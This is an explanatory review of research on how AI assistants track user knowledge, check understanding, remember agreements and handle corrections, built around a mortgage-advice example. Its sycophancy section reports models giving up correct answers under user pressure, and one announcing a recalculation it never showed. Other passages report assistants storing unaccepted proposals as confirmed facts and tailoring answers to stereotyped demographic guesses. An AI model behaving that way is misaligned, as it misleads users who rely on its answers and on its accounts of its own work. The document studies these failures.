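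In the mortgage conversation, "I see" in turn 3 raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.46, and the objection in turn 5 lowers it to 0.15. An assistant that took "I see" as proof of understanding would have no reason to look for a misunderstanding behind the objection.

Tutoring software has used this kind of calculation for decades. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, the program keeps a separate estimate for each skill and updates it after each answer. It also allows for learning, so if the person has a 0.3 chance of learning the point from the next explanation, an estimate of 0.75 becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), later versions also account for forgetting, and some researchers now use language models to find evidence of each skill in what students say.

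The difficulty of the question should also affect the update, because a wrong answer to a hard question is weaker evidence of a gap than a wrong answer to an easy one. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) gives the example of a student whose estimated knowledge is 0.64 and who fails when the difficulty of the tutor's questions rises from 0.62 to 0.72.

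A probability also doesn't show what the person believes instead. An estimate of 0.15 suggests that the person needs help, but the assistant has to recognize the doubling rule to know what to correct. Language models may help here because they can interpret free text. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a language model to knowledge tracing improved estimates of what students knew.

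### How people react to adapted advice

A good estimate is useful only if it leads to a better explanation. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) cites GuideEval, a 2025 benchmark on which language models failed to adapt their guidance to what learners understood. People tend to like it when models do adapt. In a follow-up to the typing study, 16 of the participants compared three answers to questions they had asked earlier. Their average satisfaction, out of 5, was 3.59 for answers that ignored their expertise. It was 4.01 for answers based on their own rating of their expertise, and about the same, 3.98, for answers based on the model's estimate from their typing.

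Some additions to an answer may suit novices and experts alike, in which case the model doesn't need to estimate what the person knows. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, had 251 people use a scripted chatbot that recommended laptop specifications, such as 8–16 GB of RAM. Participants got one of four versions at random: the specification alone, the specification with a label such as "entry-level", the specification with a sentence on what the part does, or the specification with both. People who rated their knowledge of laptops from 1 to 4 out of 7 counted as novices, and the rest as experts.

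| Average agreement (out of 5) | Novices, bare | Novices, all three | Experts, bare | Experts, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate amount of information" | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| "I learned new information" | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Novices gained from the explanations but not from the labels alone, probably because "mid-range" means little to someone who doesn't know what RAM is. Experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between versions, although the expertise reversal effect would predict that experts find the extra text a nuisance. Their average rating for the amount of information was higher with the additions. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend one version for everybody.

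This advice probably holds only for short additions, because each explanation in the study was a single sentence, which an expert can skip in a second or two. The study also measured people's opinions rather than what they learned. In the mortgage conversation, it would be sensible to tell everyone in one sentence that interest accrues on the remaining debt, and to give the month-by-month calculation only to people who turn out to need it.

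### Tracking beliefs that change

An explanation is supposed to change what the person believes, so a first-turn estimate of what they know soon goes out of date. Park and colleagues found that, within a session, people's ratings of their own expertise rose as they became familiar with a topic and fell when they met something unexpected.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe. In a classic test, the test-taker reads about someone who misses an event, such as an object being moved, and must say what that person now believes. Language models pass some of these tests, but according to *UserHarness* (2026), they remain unreliable when the wording changes, when one person has beliefs about another's beliefs, or when the test takes place in a dialogue. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) adds that most tests cover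 a single scene and that high scores may come from shortcuts.

Testing whether a model tracks a person's beliefs over time requires knowing when those beliefs changed. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) generates dialogues in which a speaker changes their mind at a turn chosen in advance, then asks what the speaker believed before and after the change. An explainer needs both answers. To explain why the doubling rule fails, for example, the assistant has to remember that the person believed it, but shouldn't treat them as though they still do.

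Models also form guesses about who the person is. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) uses probes to track a model's estimate of a user's demographic group from the user's introduction through six more rounds of conversation. The probes can return "no information" instead of a group when the user has revealed nothing.

Poelitz and colleagues tested how well a model keeps track of a shared task. Each of 40 people solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces and had to describe it to the other, who had 24 similar pieces to choose from. The same four pieces appeared in every puzzle, so a pair could settle on names for them and improve. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's board.

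Pairs solved more puzzles when they shared a view of the board, but their accuracy didn't improve from one puzzle to the next, with or without the shared view. One participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. Another asked whether they had placed a piece correctly, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece.

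In earlier studies, human pairs clarified and corrected more when they couldn't see the same things, but in Poelitz and colleagues' study, the people and the model did so less. The researchers suspect that people stopped trying because the model didn't build on their efforts. The study had no human pairs for direct comparison, and newer models may do better.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 also treated information that only it had as shared. When it was placing the pieces, it referred to them by ID numbers that participants couldn't see. Participants adapted by remembering the numbers or asking for a list. An assistant that writes "amortisation" without explaining it makes the same mistake. People also overestimate what their listeners know, but they usually rely on the listener's reaction to correct the mistake.

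### Remembering what was agreed

An assistant can know a great deal about someone and still lose track of what the two of them have agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 160 scenarios. In one, the assistant proposes to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version and moves on without responding in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the proposal and ask if the user didn't respond. It gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always asking scores zero.

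The researchers tested four language models with four memory systems, with no memory, and with the full conversation history. No combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. With Qwen3.8-Flash, two of the memory systems scored 75% on existing tests of remembering preferences or updated facts, but only 11% and 23% on this test. When models had the full history, 71% of their errors occurred even though they had the relevant evidence.

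Memory can also make these estimates worse. Chen and colleagues tested two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the proposals in their memories that the user had not accepted, the assistants had recorded 86–100% as confirmed information or facts about the user.

The proposed remedy is a ledger that records each proposal, who made it, whether the other party accepted it and where it applies. The assistant checks the ledger before any action with real consequences. With the full history available, the ledger raised the share of correct pairs from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen3.8-Flash, but about half of the pairs were still wrong. Acceptance is also less clear in real conversations. In the WildChat logs, people accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24%.

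These tests concern actions, but explanations can go wrong in the same way. In the mortgage conversation, the person never confirmed that "cheaper" meant total cost. If the assistant stores "cares most about total cost" in its memory, it may compare car loans a month later without mentioning monthly payments. A better entry would be "I assumed total cost, and the person hasn't confirmed this."

### Letting the person see and correct the user model

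The team that built the probes also used them to make TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows the chatbot's estimates beside the conversation. People can change an estimate and get a new answer. Nineteen participants used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were correct more often for men (70%) than for women (59%), though the group was small and highly educated.

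The dashboard let participants see stereotyping that they would have missed in a single conversation. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Seeing a wrong estimate could also explain an odd answer, as when a man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see that the system had classified him as female.

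Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7) and to control them (6.0), but five were uncomfortable with the chatbot making such inferences. Correcting the estimates can be unpleasant too. One participant pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low".

An explainer can avoid much of this by showing what it assumes about the person's knowledge rather than about who they are. The mortgage assistant could write, "I'm assuming you haven't compared loans before. Tell me if you'd like less background." This needs no dashboard, and the person can correct it without revealing their age or income. But this approach depends on people knowing how much they understand, so when the decision matters, the assistant should still ask a test question, which may also help the person learn. The assistant then has to apply any correction in later turns,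 or the person will have to repeat it, as the participant with the rotated puzzle piece did.

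## Explaining in steps and checking understanding

The assistant in the mortgage conversation recommends a loan, explains a figure and gives its reasons, but it never asks the person a question. In the 65 conversations that Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022) studied in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, a third of the experts' turns were mainly questions. The conversations come from a video series by the magazine *Wired*, in which an expert explains one topic, such as black holes or lasers, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague.

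### Ten explanation moves

Wachsmuth and Alshomary listed ten moves that either party can make, and five annotators labeled each of the 1,550 turns with the one that fitted best. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43), so small differences between moves mean little. In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024), Alshomary, Lange and colleagues later used the same labels for 399 exchanges from the Reddit forum ELI5. The percentages below are shares of all turns by both parties.

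| Move | Example from a mortgage conversation | Expert videos | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prior knowledge | "Have you compared loans before?" | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Test understanding | "So why does the longer loan cost so much more?" | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Provide an explanation | "Interest accrues on the remaining debt." | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Request an explanation | "Why is the second figure so high?" | 9.2% | 30.1% |
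| Signal understanding | "I see." | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| Signal non-understanding | "You've lost me." | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Provide feedback | "No, it more than doubles." | 18.4% | 26.7% |
| Provide an assessment (rephrase the other's words or hint) | "So you'd expect it to grow in step with the years?" | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Provide extra information | "Some lenders charge for early repayment." | 3.1% | 0.5% |
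| Other | "Hello!" | 3.8% | 0.5% |

Tests of prior knowledge or understanding make up 11% of turns in the videos and 1% on Reddit. In the videos, the experts gave nearly all of these tests, and the listeners explained something themselves in 36% of their turns. When a five-year-old asks about blockchain, for example, the expert first checks what the child knows, the child explains something, and then the expert explains blockchain.

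The kinds of turns varied with how much the listener knew. Feedback fell from 26% of turns with children to 10% with colleagues, while statements of information rose from 34% to 53% and turns about related topics from 8% to 31%. Check questions also became rarer as the listener knew more, but requests for explanation stayed about equally common at every level. These figures come from edited videos, with 13 conversations at each level, and nobody tested what the listeners learned. The videos are therefore good evidence of how experts adapt when they want to be understood, but weak evidence that the adaptation works.

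### Which patterns go with success

Annotators rated how satisfied the questioner seemed in each of the Reddit exchanges on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives a rough measure of success. About a quarter of the exchanges scored 1, and about a quarter scored 5.

Disagreement was the clearest sign of low satisfaction. Of the turns that expressed disagreement, 59% came from exchanges with the lowest satisfaction score and 2% from exchanges with the highest. Of the turns that expressed agreement, 17% came from exchanges with the lowest score and 35% from exchanges with the highest. These figures are partly circular because the annotators judged satisfaction from the same text.

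Checking seemed to be associated with failed explanations. Nine of the 17 tests of understanding and ten of the 17 tests of prior knowledge came from exchanges with the lowest score. Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers only started checking after an explanation had gone wrong. There are too few cases to show whether checking helps.

The order of turns may be more useful. In the most common pattern, the person asked and the explainer answered three times. Of the 14 exchanges that followed this pattern, 12 scored 4 or 5. Six exchanges went on to a fourth round, and none scored above 3. The fourth round probably didn't cause the low scores, since people who have understood tend to stop asking. But an explainer can notice a fourth round and treat it as a reason to try something different.

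Language models can also pick up some of these patterns. Alshomary and colleagues trained them to predict the satisfaction score. The best model's predictions were off by an average of 1.05 points when its input included labels for each turn, such as "question" or "disagreement", and by 1.17 points without them. Always guessing the average score gave an average error of 1.42 points.

### A protocol that records what is still unclear

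Explainers on Reddit choose when to check understanding, but a formal protocol can make tracking it part of the rules. Shaheen and colleagues describe one by Arioua and colleagues that builds on Walton's scheme. The protocol adds an "understanding store" that lists what the user still doesn't understand. The transfer of understanding counts as successful only when every item is cleared, so an explainer who follows the protocol should not end the dialogue while any remain.

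In the mortgage conversation, the list would be empty after turn 3, because "I see" raises no issue. The objection in turn 5 would add the item "why the interest more than doubles". Turn 6 explains this, but in turn 7 the person moves on to asking how sure the assistant is. Nothing shows that they followed the explanation, so the item should still be on the list after turn 8.

A protocol also needs a rule for clearing items. Madumal and colleagues based their protocol on real explanation dialogues and use a double acknowledgement, in which the explainee says they are satisfied and the explainer acknowledges it. The example dialogue for Shaheen and colleagues' protocol has a similar safeguard. Two of three doctors want to close the discussion, but the third objects that nobody has responded to a suggested thyroid test. They discuss the test, and then all three agree to close.

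Both rules protect people who want to say more, but not people who wrongly believe they have understood. For the mortgage, a better rule would clear the item only after the person correctly answers a question that someone who believes the doubling rule would get wrong.

### Prompting a model to check and adapt

The simplest way to get a language model to check a person's understanding is to ask for it in the prompt. Fichtel and colleagues tested this with 300 people recruited online and analysed the 277 who stayed on topic. Each person chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, about the rules of the board game Quarto, black hole formation or the human sleep cycle. Their task was to learn until they felt confident explaining the topic to someone else.

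For 138 participants, a one-sentence prompt told the model to act as an explainer. For the other 139, the prompt defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both without mentioning that it was doing so. Afterwards, all participants judged whether 14 statements about the topic were correct (comprehension) and answered five multiple-choice questions about applying it (enabledness). They also rated how much the model had taken account of their understanding and encouraged them to think.

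| | Plain prompt | Monitoring and scaffolding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rated interactivity (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Self-rated comprehension before (out of 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated comprehension after (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the longer prompt, the model tested prior knowledge and asked check questions more often, and the participants volunteered more information and did more of the explaining. They also rated the conversations as more interactive. But neither test score differed significantly between the groups.

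A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit for comprehension, but could have missed a useful gain in enabledness. The 95% confidence interval for comprehension runs from about 4 points in favour of the plain prompt to 3 points in favour of the longer one. For enabledness, it runs from 3 points in favour of the plain prompt to 8 in favour of the longer one.

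The comprehension test was also fairly coarse. It used true-or-false statements, so a person who knew half of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 75%. Participants took the test only after the chat, so nobody knows how much they knew before it.

With the longer prompt, fewer people got about ten statements right, and more scored higher or lower. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt helped some participants, which an average would hide. The evidence for this is slight, because the standard deviation rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 points. If the prompt helped some people, it must also have held others back, since the average stayed the same.

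The model did not consistently simplify its explanations after participants showed confusion. In 14 of the chats with the longer prompt, a program detected a participant signalling that they had not understood. The difficulty of the model's explanations, measured by an index based on long sentences and long words, then fell by 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes but rose by 38% for Quarto. Similar programs tested by Wachsmuth and Alshomary were poor at detecting such signals, scoring 0.21 to 0.34 out of 1. Simpler wording is also only one way to help, as a worked example from a game of Quarto may need longer sentences and still be clearer.

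In one chat with the longer prompt, the participant was still working out how a player wins at Quarto when the model posed a puzzle about strategy. The participant replied, "I have another question, excuse me". With the plain prompt, someone who had never heard of black holes got a long answer and asked to take it "bit by bit". In both chats the participant had to adjust the explanation, which some people won't do. In a small trial run, one participant blamed themselves for not knowing the topic afterwards, although the model might have explained it badly.

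Models released since 2024 may follow such a prompt more consistently. For any model, though, the study is a good reason not to treat more questions, longer chats or higher ratings as proof of better understanding.

### When dialogue does help

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared a dialogue with a static report. Both explained a program that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group chose questions from a list, such as which attributes had mattered most, and read the answers in a chat window. The other group got all the explanations at once. Before learning about the program, participants made predictions for ten people. Afterwards, they said what the program would predict for the same ten.

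The groups started at a similar level, but the interactive group did better at the end (p = 0.004). Based on the published test statistic, a random member of the interactive group would outscore a random member of the other group about 65% of the time. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants seem not to have noticed the benefit.

The study recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. It excluded some people because they had justified their final answers with an irrelevant attribute, planted as an attention check. They gave these justifications after seeing the explanations, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. Participants couldn't type their own questions and no language model took part, so any real benefit came from choosing what to read and in what order. The participants who did best typically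 asked which attributes mattered most and then what would happen if one of them changed.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared free conversation with a fixed list of questions as ways to question a planning system. 131 people planned a family's afternoon, choosing among 19 goals that could not all be met. Half asked questions in their own words through GPT-4.1-mini, and the other half chose questions from the list and got answers built from templates. People found the language model's explanations more helpful, but their plans did not score significantly higher, averaging 20.8 out of a possible 27 points, compared with 20.5 for the group using the list.

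Even with the language model, the system had suggested 62% of the questions people asked. Fouilhé and colleagues added the suggestions because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions. An explainer who only says "any questions?" relies on the person who understands the topic least to come up with them.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect in *SIMXAI*. They took an older chat system that explains a prediction program and substituted a language model for the part that handles conversation, leaving the underlying explanations unchanged. Thirty people used both versions. They answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new version and 59.0% with the old one, and needed fewer turns with the new version. The old version sometimes misread follow-up questions, for example by losing track of what "it" referred to.

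| Study | What it compared | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fichtel and colleagues | Two prompts for the same chat model | Judge statements and apply the topic after the chat | No significant difference |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Chosen questions and a static report | Predict a program's output without help | Chosen questions better |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Free conversation and fixed questions | Make a plan with the system's help | No significant difference |
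| Nguyen and colleagues | New and old chat systems | Find answers by using the chat | New system much better |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Only Mindlin and colleagues compared dialogue with a static text. Participants in the study of the two prompts could all ask whatever they liked, and those in the planning study could all at least choose questions, so both comparison groups had much of what a dialogue offers. The old chat system often failed to provide the information at all, which left a lot of room for improvement.

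The task also matters, because people who answer questions with the chat in front of them show that they can find information in it, which is easier than remembering the information or using it later. Together, the studies suggest that people benefit from being able to get the information they are missing. They give little evidence that a model's checking questions add much by themselves, perhaps because the model often did nothing useful with the replies.

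What the explainer says also matters. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained human explainers taught Quarto to 104 students. They focused on the rules and pieces, focused on goals and strategy, or linked the two by explaining how the rules make certain strategies possible. Students who got the linked explanation did better on enabledness than the other two groups combined (p = 0.030), but not on comprehension. The effect was small, and a test that kept the three groups separate found no significant difference. The rule-focused explanations were also much shorter than the linked ones, at about four and a half minutes compared with seven and a half. Still, linking is easy to try. The mortgage assistant could explain how interest accrues and add that this is why early extra repayments save the most.

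### Telling, guiding and explaining back

When a person makes a mistake, the explainer can tell them the answer, guide them towards it with questions, or ask them to explain their reasoning. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a maths lesson in which a pupil works out 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. In one reply, the explainer says that 6 × 9 is 54 and that adding 2 makes 56. In another, the explainer asks what 6 × 9 is and what the pupil gets after adding 2.

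Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o read real tutoring conversations, including replies by expert teachers, and write out the steps the teachers followed. People with no experience of maths tutoring then replied to pupils' mistakes. Their replies came closer to the experts' in quality when they were given these steps than when they were given steps that experts had written themselves. This suggests that someone who wants a model to guide pupils should give it examples of good replies as well as rules.

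The quality scores measured how useful, caring and human the replies seemed, not what pupils learned. A pupil who gets a well-phrased question may do no better on the next sum than one who is told that the answer is 56. To find out which kind of reply teaches more, researchers have to randomly assign learners to each kind and test them later without the tutor.

Some evidence for guiding comes from outside tutoring. Fichtel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI system framed its explanations as questions than when it stated them. Spotting faulty logic differs from learning how loans work, but both require people to think the matter through.

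The study of the two prompts found only a correlation between explaining back and comprehension. Among participants with the longer prompt, those who explained more tended to score higher on comprehension (Kendall's tau of 0.16). If we pick two of these participants at random and ignore ties, the one who explained more would also have the higher score about 58% of the time. Explaining may have helped them learn, or people who already knew more may have found it easier to explain. The first possibility is plausible because a 1994 study by Chi and colleagues found that prompting learners to explain material to themselves improved their understanding.

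The number of explanations the model gave correlated with comprehension about equally strongly (0.17), so replacing explanations entirely with questions would be a mistake. Questions also take time. Participants with the longer prompt took about 100 seconds on average to read a message and reply, so one extra exchange uses about a ninth of a 15-minute chat.

An explainer can reasonably choose a method based on what the person is missing. If they lack a fact they can't work out, such as the size of a fee, the explainer should tell them. If they know the pieces but haven't put them together, a guiding question may be enough. Asking the person to explain the idea back is most useful when the explainer needs to know what they believe, because a reason in their own words is harder to guess than a yes or no, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

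### A procedure for the mortgage conversation

The steps below combine these findings into a sequence for the mortgage conversation. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. An explainer should skip any step whose result wouldn't change the next message.

1. Find out where to start. After giving the total interest on the 15-year loan, the assistant asks what the person would expect it to be over 30 years. If they say about 169,400, it has found the doubling rule before the rule can turn into an objection.

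2. Explain the one point that everything else depends on, and link it to the decision. "You pay interest each month on what you still owe. On the longer loan you owe more for longer, so the interest adds up faster than the years do. That's the price of the lower monthly payment." The early-repayment fees can wait.

3. Ask a question that the doubling rule can't answer. "After five years you'd still owe about 149,100 on the 15-year loan and 183,700 on the 30-year loan. Which one would charge you more interest the next month, and why?"

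4. Answer the person's own questions first, and keep a list of what is still open. When they ask in turn 7 how sure the assistant is, it answers that. Then it offers to return to the interest, because they haven't yet shown that they understand why it more than doubles.

5. If the first explanation fails, make the step smaller by looking only at the first month. Both loans charge the same interest then, but the payment on the 15-year loan removes about three times as much of the debt. The assistant then asks which debt will be smaller in the second month.

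6. If the second explanation fails too, stop rewording it and ask how the person arrived at their own figure. The assistant has probably misjudged what they believe, or they lack an idea that both explanations relied on. If they explain that they doubled 84,700, the assistant can start from their rule instead of its own formula. Doubling would be right if each half of the 30-year loan cost 84,700 in interest. In fact the first 15 years cost about 129,000, because the debt stays high, and the last 15 cost about 57,500. If this makes no sense to them either, the missing idea may be what a yearly rate of 5% means for a single month, and the explanation should go back to that.

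7. Finish with a case the person hasn't seen. A 20-year loan lasts a third longer than a 15-year loan, so the assistant asks whether its total interest would be a third higher, or more or less than that. Simple proportion gives about 112,900, but the real figure is about 116,800. If the person says "more" and can explain why, the assistant can take the item off its list. If they would rather stop, it should let them, and tell them that they can compare the two totals without this point but will need it to judge what paying extra each month would save.

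## Correcting errors and answering disagreement

A mistake in a conversation stays in the text that a language model processes before every reply. Suppose the mortgage assistant had guessed early on that the person could afford 1,600 a month. It might then recommend the 15-year loan, calculate when the person would be debt-free and suggest what to do with the money afterwards. Each reply would follow sensibly from the one before, but all would depend on a guess the person never confirmed.

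### One question spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when information arrives bit by bit. They split complete instructions for tasks with known answers into pieces. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. By the last message, the model has all the information in the complete problem.

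When models received a task in pieces over several messages, their scores fell by an average of 39% relative to their original scores, across 15 models and six kinds of task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in maths, a drop of 23%, and from 93.0 to 46.0 in database queries, a drop of about half. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the fall.

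Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and found that the models mainly became less consistent. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points for the same instruction. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. Models that reason before answering did no better, and setting output randomness to zero didn't solve it.

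The simulated user was unusually cooperative and never changed their mind, so Laban and colleagues expect larger losses in real conversations. But Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36% of people's later messages make sense without the earlier ones, so the model doesn't need to combine information from several messages to answer them.

Newer models still lose accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026) describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks with a stricter rule that counted only the final answer. On a 0–100 scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, while the much older GPT-4o lost 19.

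### Why accuracy falls

Laban and colleagues found that models often give a complete answer before they have the facts, and fill the gaps with assumptions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models in two stages. The models first learned to hold back their answers and ask for missing details. They then learned to give the same final answer when information was spread over several turns as they would have given if they had seen it all at once.

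| Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message, before training | 71.5% |
| Split over several messages, before training | 44.7% |
| Split, after learning to wait | 55.6% |
| Split, after both stages | 71.7% |

Learning to wait recovered about two fifths of the loss. This may understate the role of early answers, because the first stage also made models wait too long to answer. After both stages, the five models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance in maths, so they already had the ability but did not use it. The training also lowered the smallest model's score by about eight points on problems presented as a list in a single message. Chen and colleagues did not train any model larger than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

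Another explanation is that a model's own earlier text distracts it. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last answer again. This corrected 51% of 595 wrong answers but made 15% of 1,329 right answers wrong, for a net gain of about six percentage points. Removing the replies helped all five models with tasks that required calling other software, but made four of them worse at programming, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. Some answers would also have changed on a simple rerun, but on 40 selected conversations with one model, removing the replies improved scores far more than a rerun did.

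Li and colleagues also removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, removing a single reply improved the result, but the harmful reply could be anywhere in the conversation, so deleting only the oldest or newest replies can't solve the problem.

Huang and colleagues found that 14% of GPT-5.2's replies in real chats carried over something unwanted from earlier replies, such as a false fact. In one chat, a person asked for code that groups data by one method and then asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem did not recur in any of the 96 cases they retested. This suggests that length alone wasn't the cause, but the test partly guarantees this result, because a model is unlikely to repeat an error that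 is no longer in the conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss in multi-turn performance to a mismatch between what people mean and what models infer. When someone adds a detail without commenting on a wrong draft, the model may take their silence as approval. Liu and colleagues report that using a second model to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction reduces the loss considerably. But the assistant then sees the new instruction instead of its own earlier replies, so the gain could come from removing those replies as much as from understanding the person better. Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't eliminate the loss. Chen and colleagues' results count against this, at least when the user eventually supplies every detail.

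Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeDT* that a plain transcript doesn't show which turns matter. Labelling each turn by its relevance improved scores in all nine combinations of model and task they tried.

These explanations are compatible. An early answer stays in the conversation, where it distracts the model later and looks settled because the person didn't object to it. An assistant can reduce the risk by keeping early answers short, marking them as provisional and restating the person's requirements before making a final recommendation.

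### How models respond to a challenge

People often try to repair a conversation by objecting, which works only if the objection moves the model toward a correct answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person at the expense of accuracy, can lead it to give up a correct answer under pressure, but a model that never gives way will keep its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both tendencies in four small open models.

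| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one | 70.5% | 73.6% | 49.9% | 17.1% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | 60.7% | 64.1% | 59.8% | 53.7% |
| Corrected it when the user gave the same note as their own view | 53.9% | 55.6% | 44.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models accepted unsupported suggestions more often than good evidence. All four models gave the same evidence less weight when it was presented as the user's opinion, so showing the model the source itself probably helps. Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, such training reduced how often Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure by 33 percentage points, but also reduced its rate of valid corrections by about 50 points.

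*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of a user's objection from the effect of the answer the user supplies. The models, mostly small, changed their answers to short factual questions mainly when the user named another answer, whether it was right or wrong. Saying only "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. Of 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, further asking corrected two and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75–95% of them, depending on the wording. Asking again probably failed because the model lacked the correct answer.

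When a user disputes a calculation, a model can redo it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, six of them on arithmetic. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 15% of its second answers. Under most of the polite challenges, it did so in 70–91%, and 85–94% of those calculations led to the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite view, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one case it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new wrong figure. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish the two models' behaviour.

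Whether a model changes its answer also depends on how the user challenges it. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for doubt. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its verdicts. Most of these models ran with little or no reasoning before answering, so they may behave differently in normal use.

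*FIGS* (2026) reports that eight more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were also often sycophantic in longer conversations. Instructing them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it made seven of them colder towards the user.

Models can also keep wrong answers after repeated corrections, as *Feedback Friction* (2025) found. Different models did this on different questions, so asking another model may help. A user's insistence can also lead a model to give no answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the open model gpt-oss declined to answer 41 percentage points more often when a user insisted on a claim and the evidence didn't settle it. But the user had also asked the model to confirm the claim, so insistence may not have been the only cause.

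### New evidence, a reason or insistence

An assistant should judge a challenge by the facts or reasons it adds. If a user disputes an interest calculation, "The bank's letter says 1,074" adds a fact, and "Twice the years should mean twice the interest" adds a reason the assistant can test. "No, you're wrong" adds very little, and repeating it adds even less. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) distinguishes challenges to a claim from challenges to the assistant's competence or role, which give no direct evidence about a particular figure.

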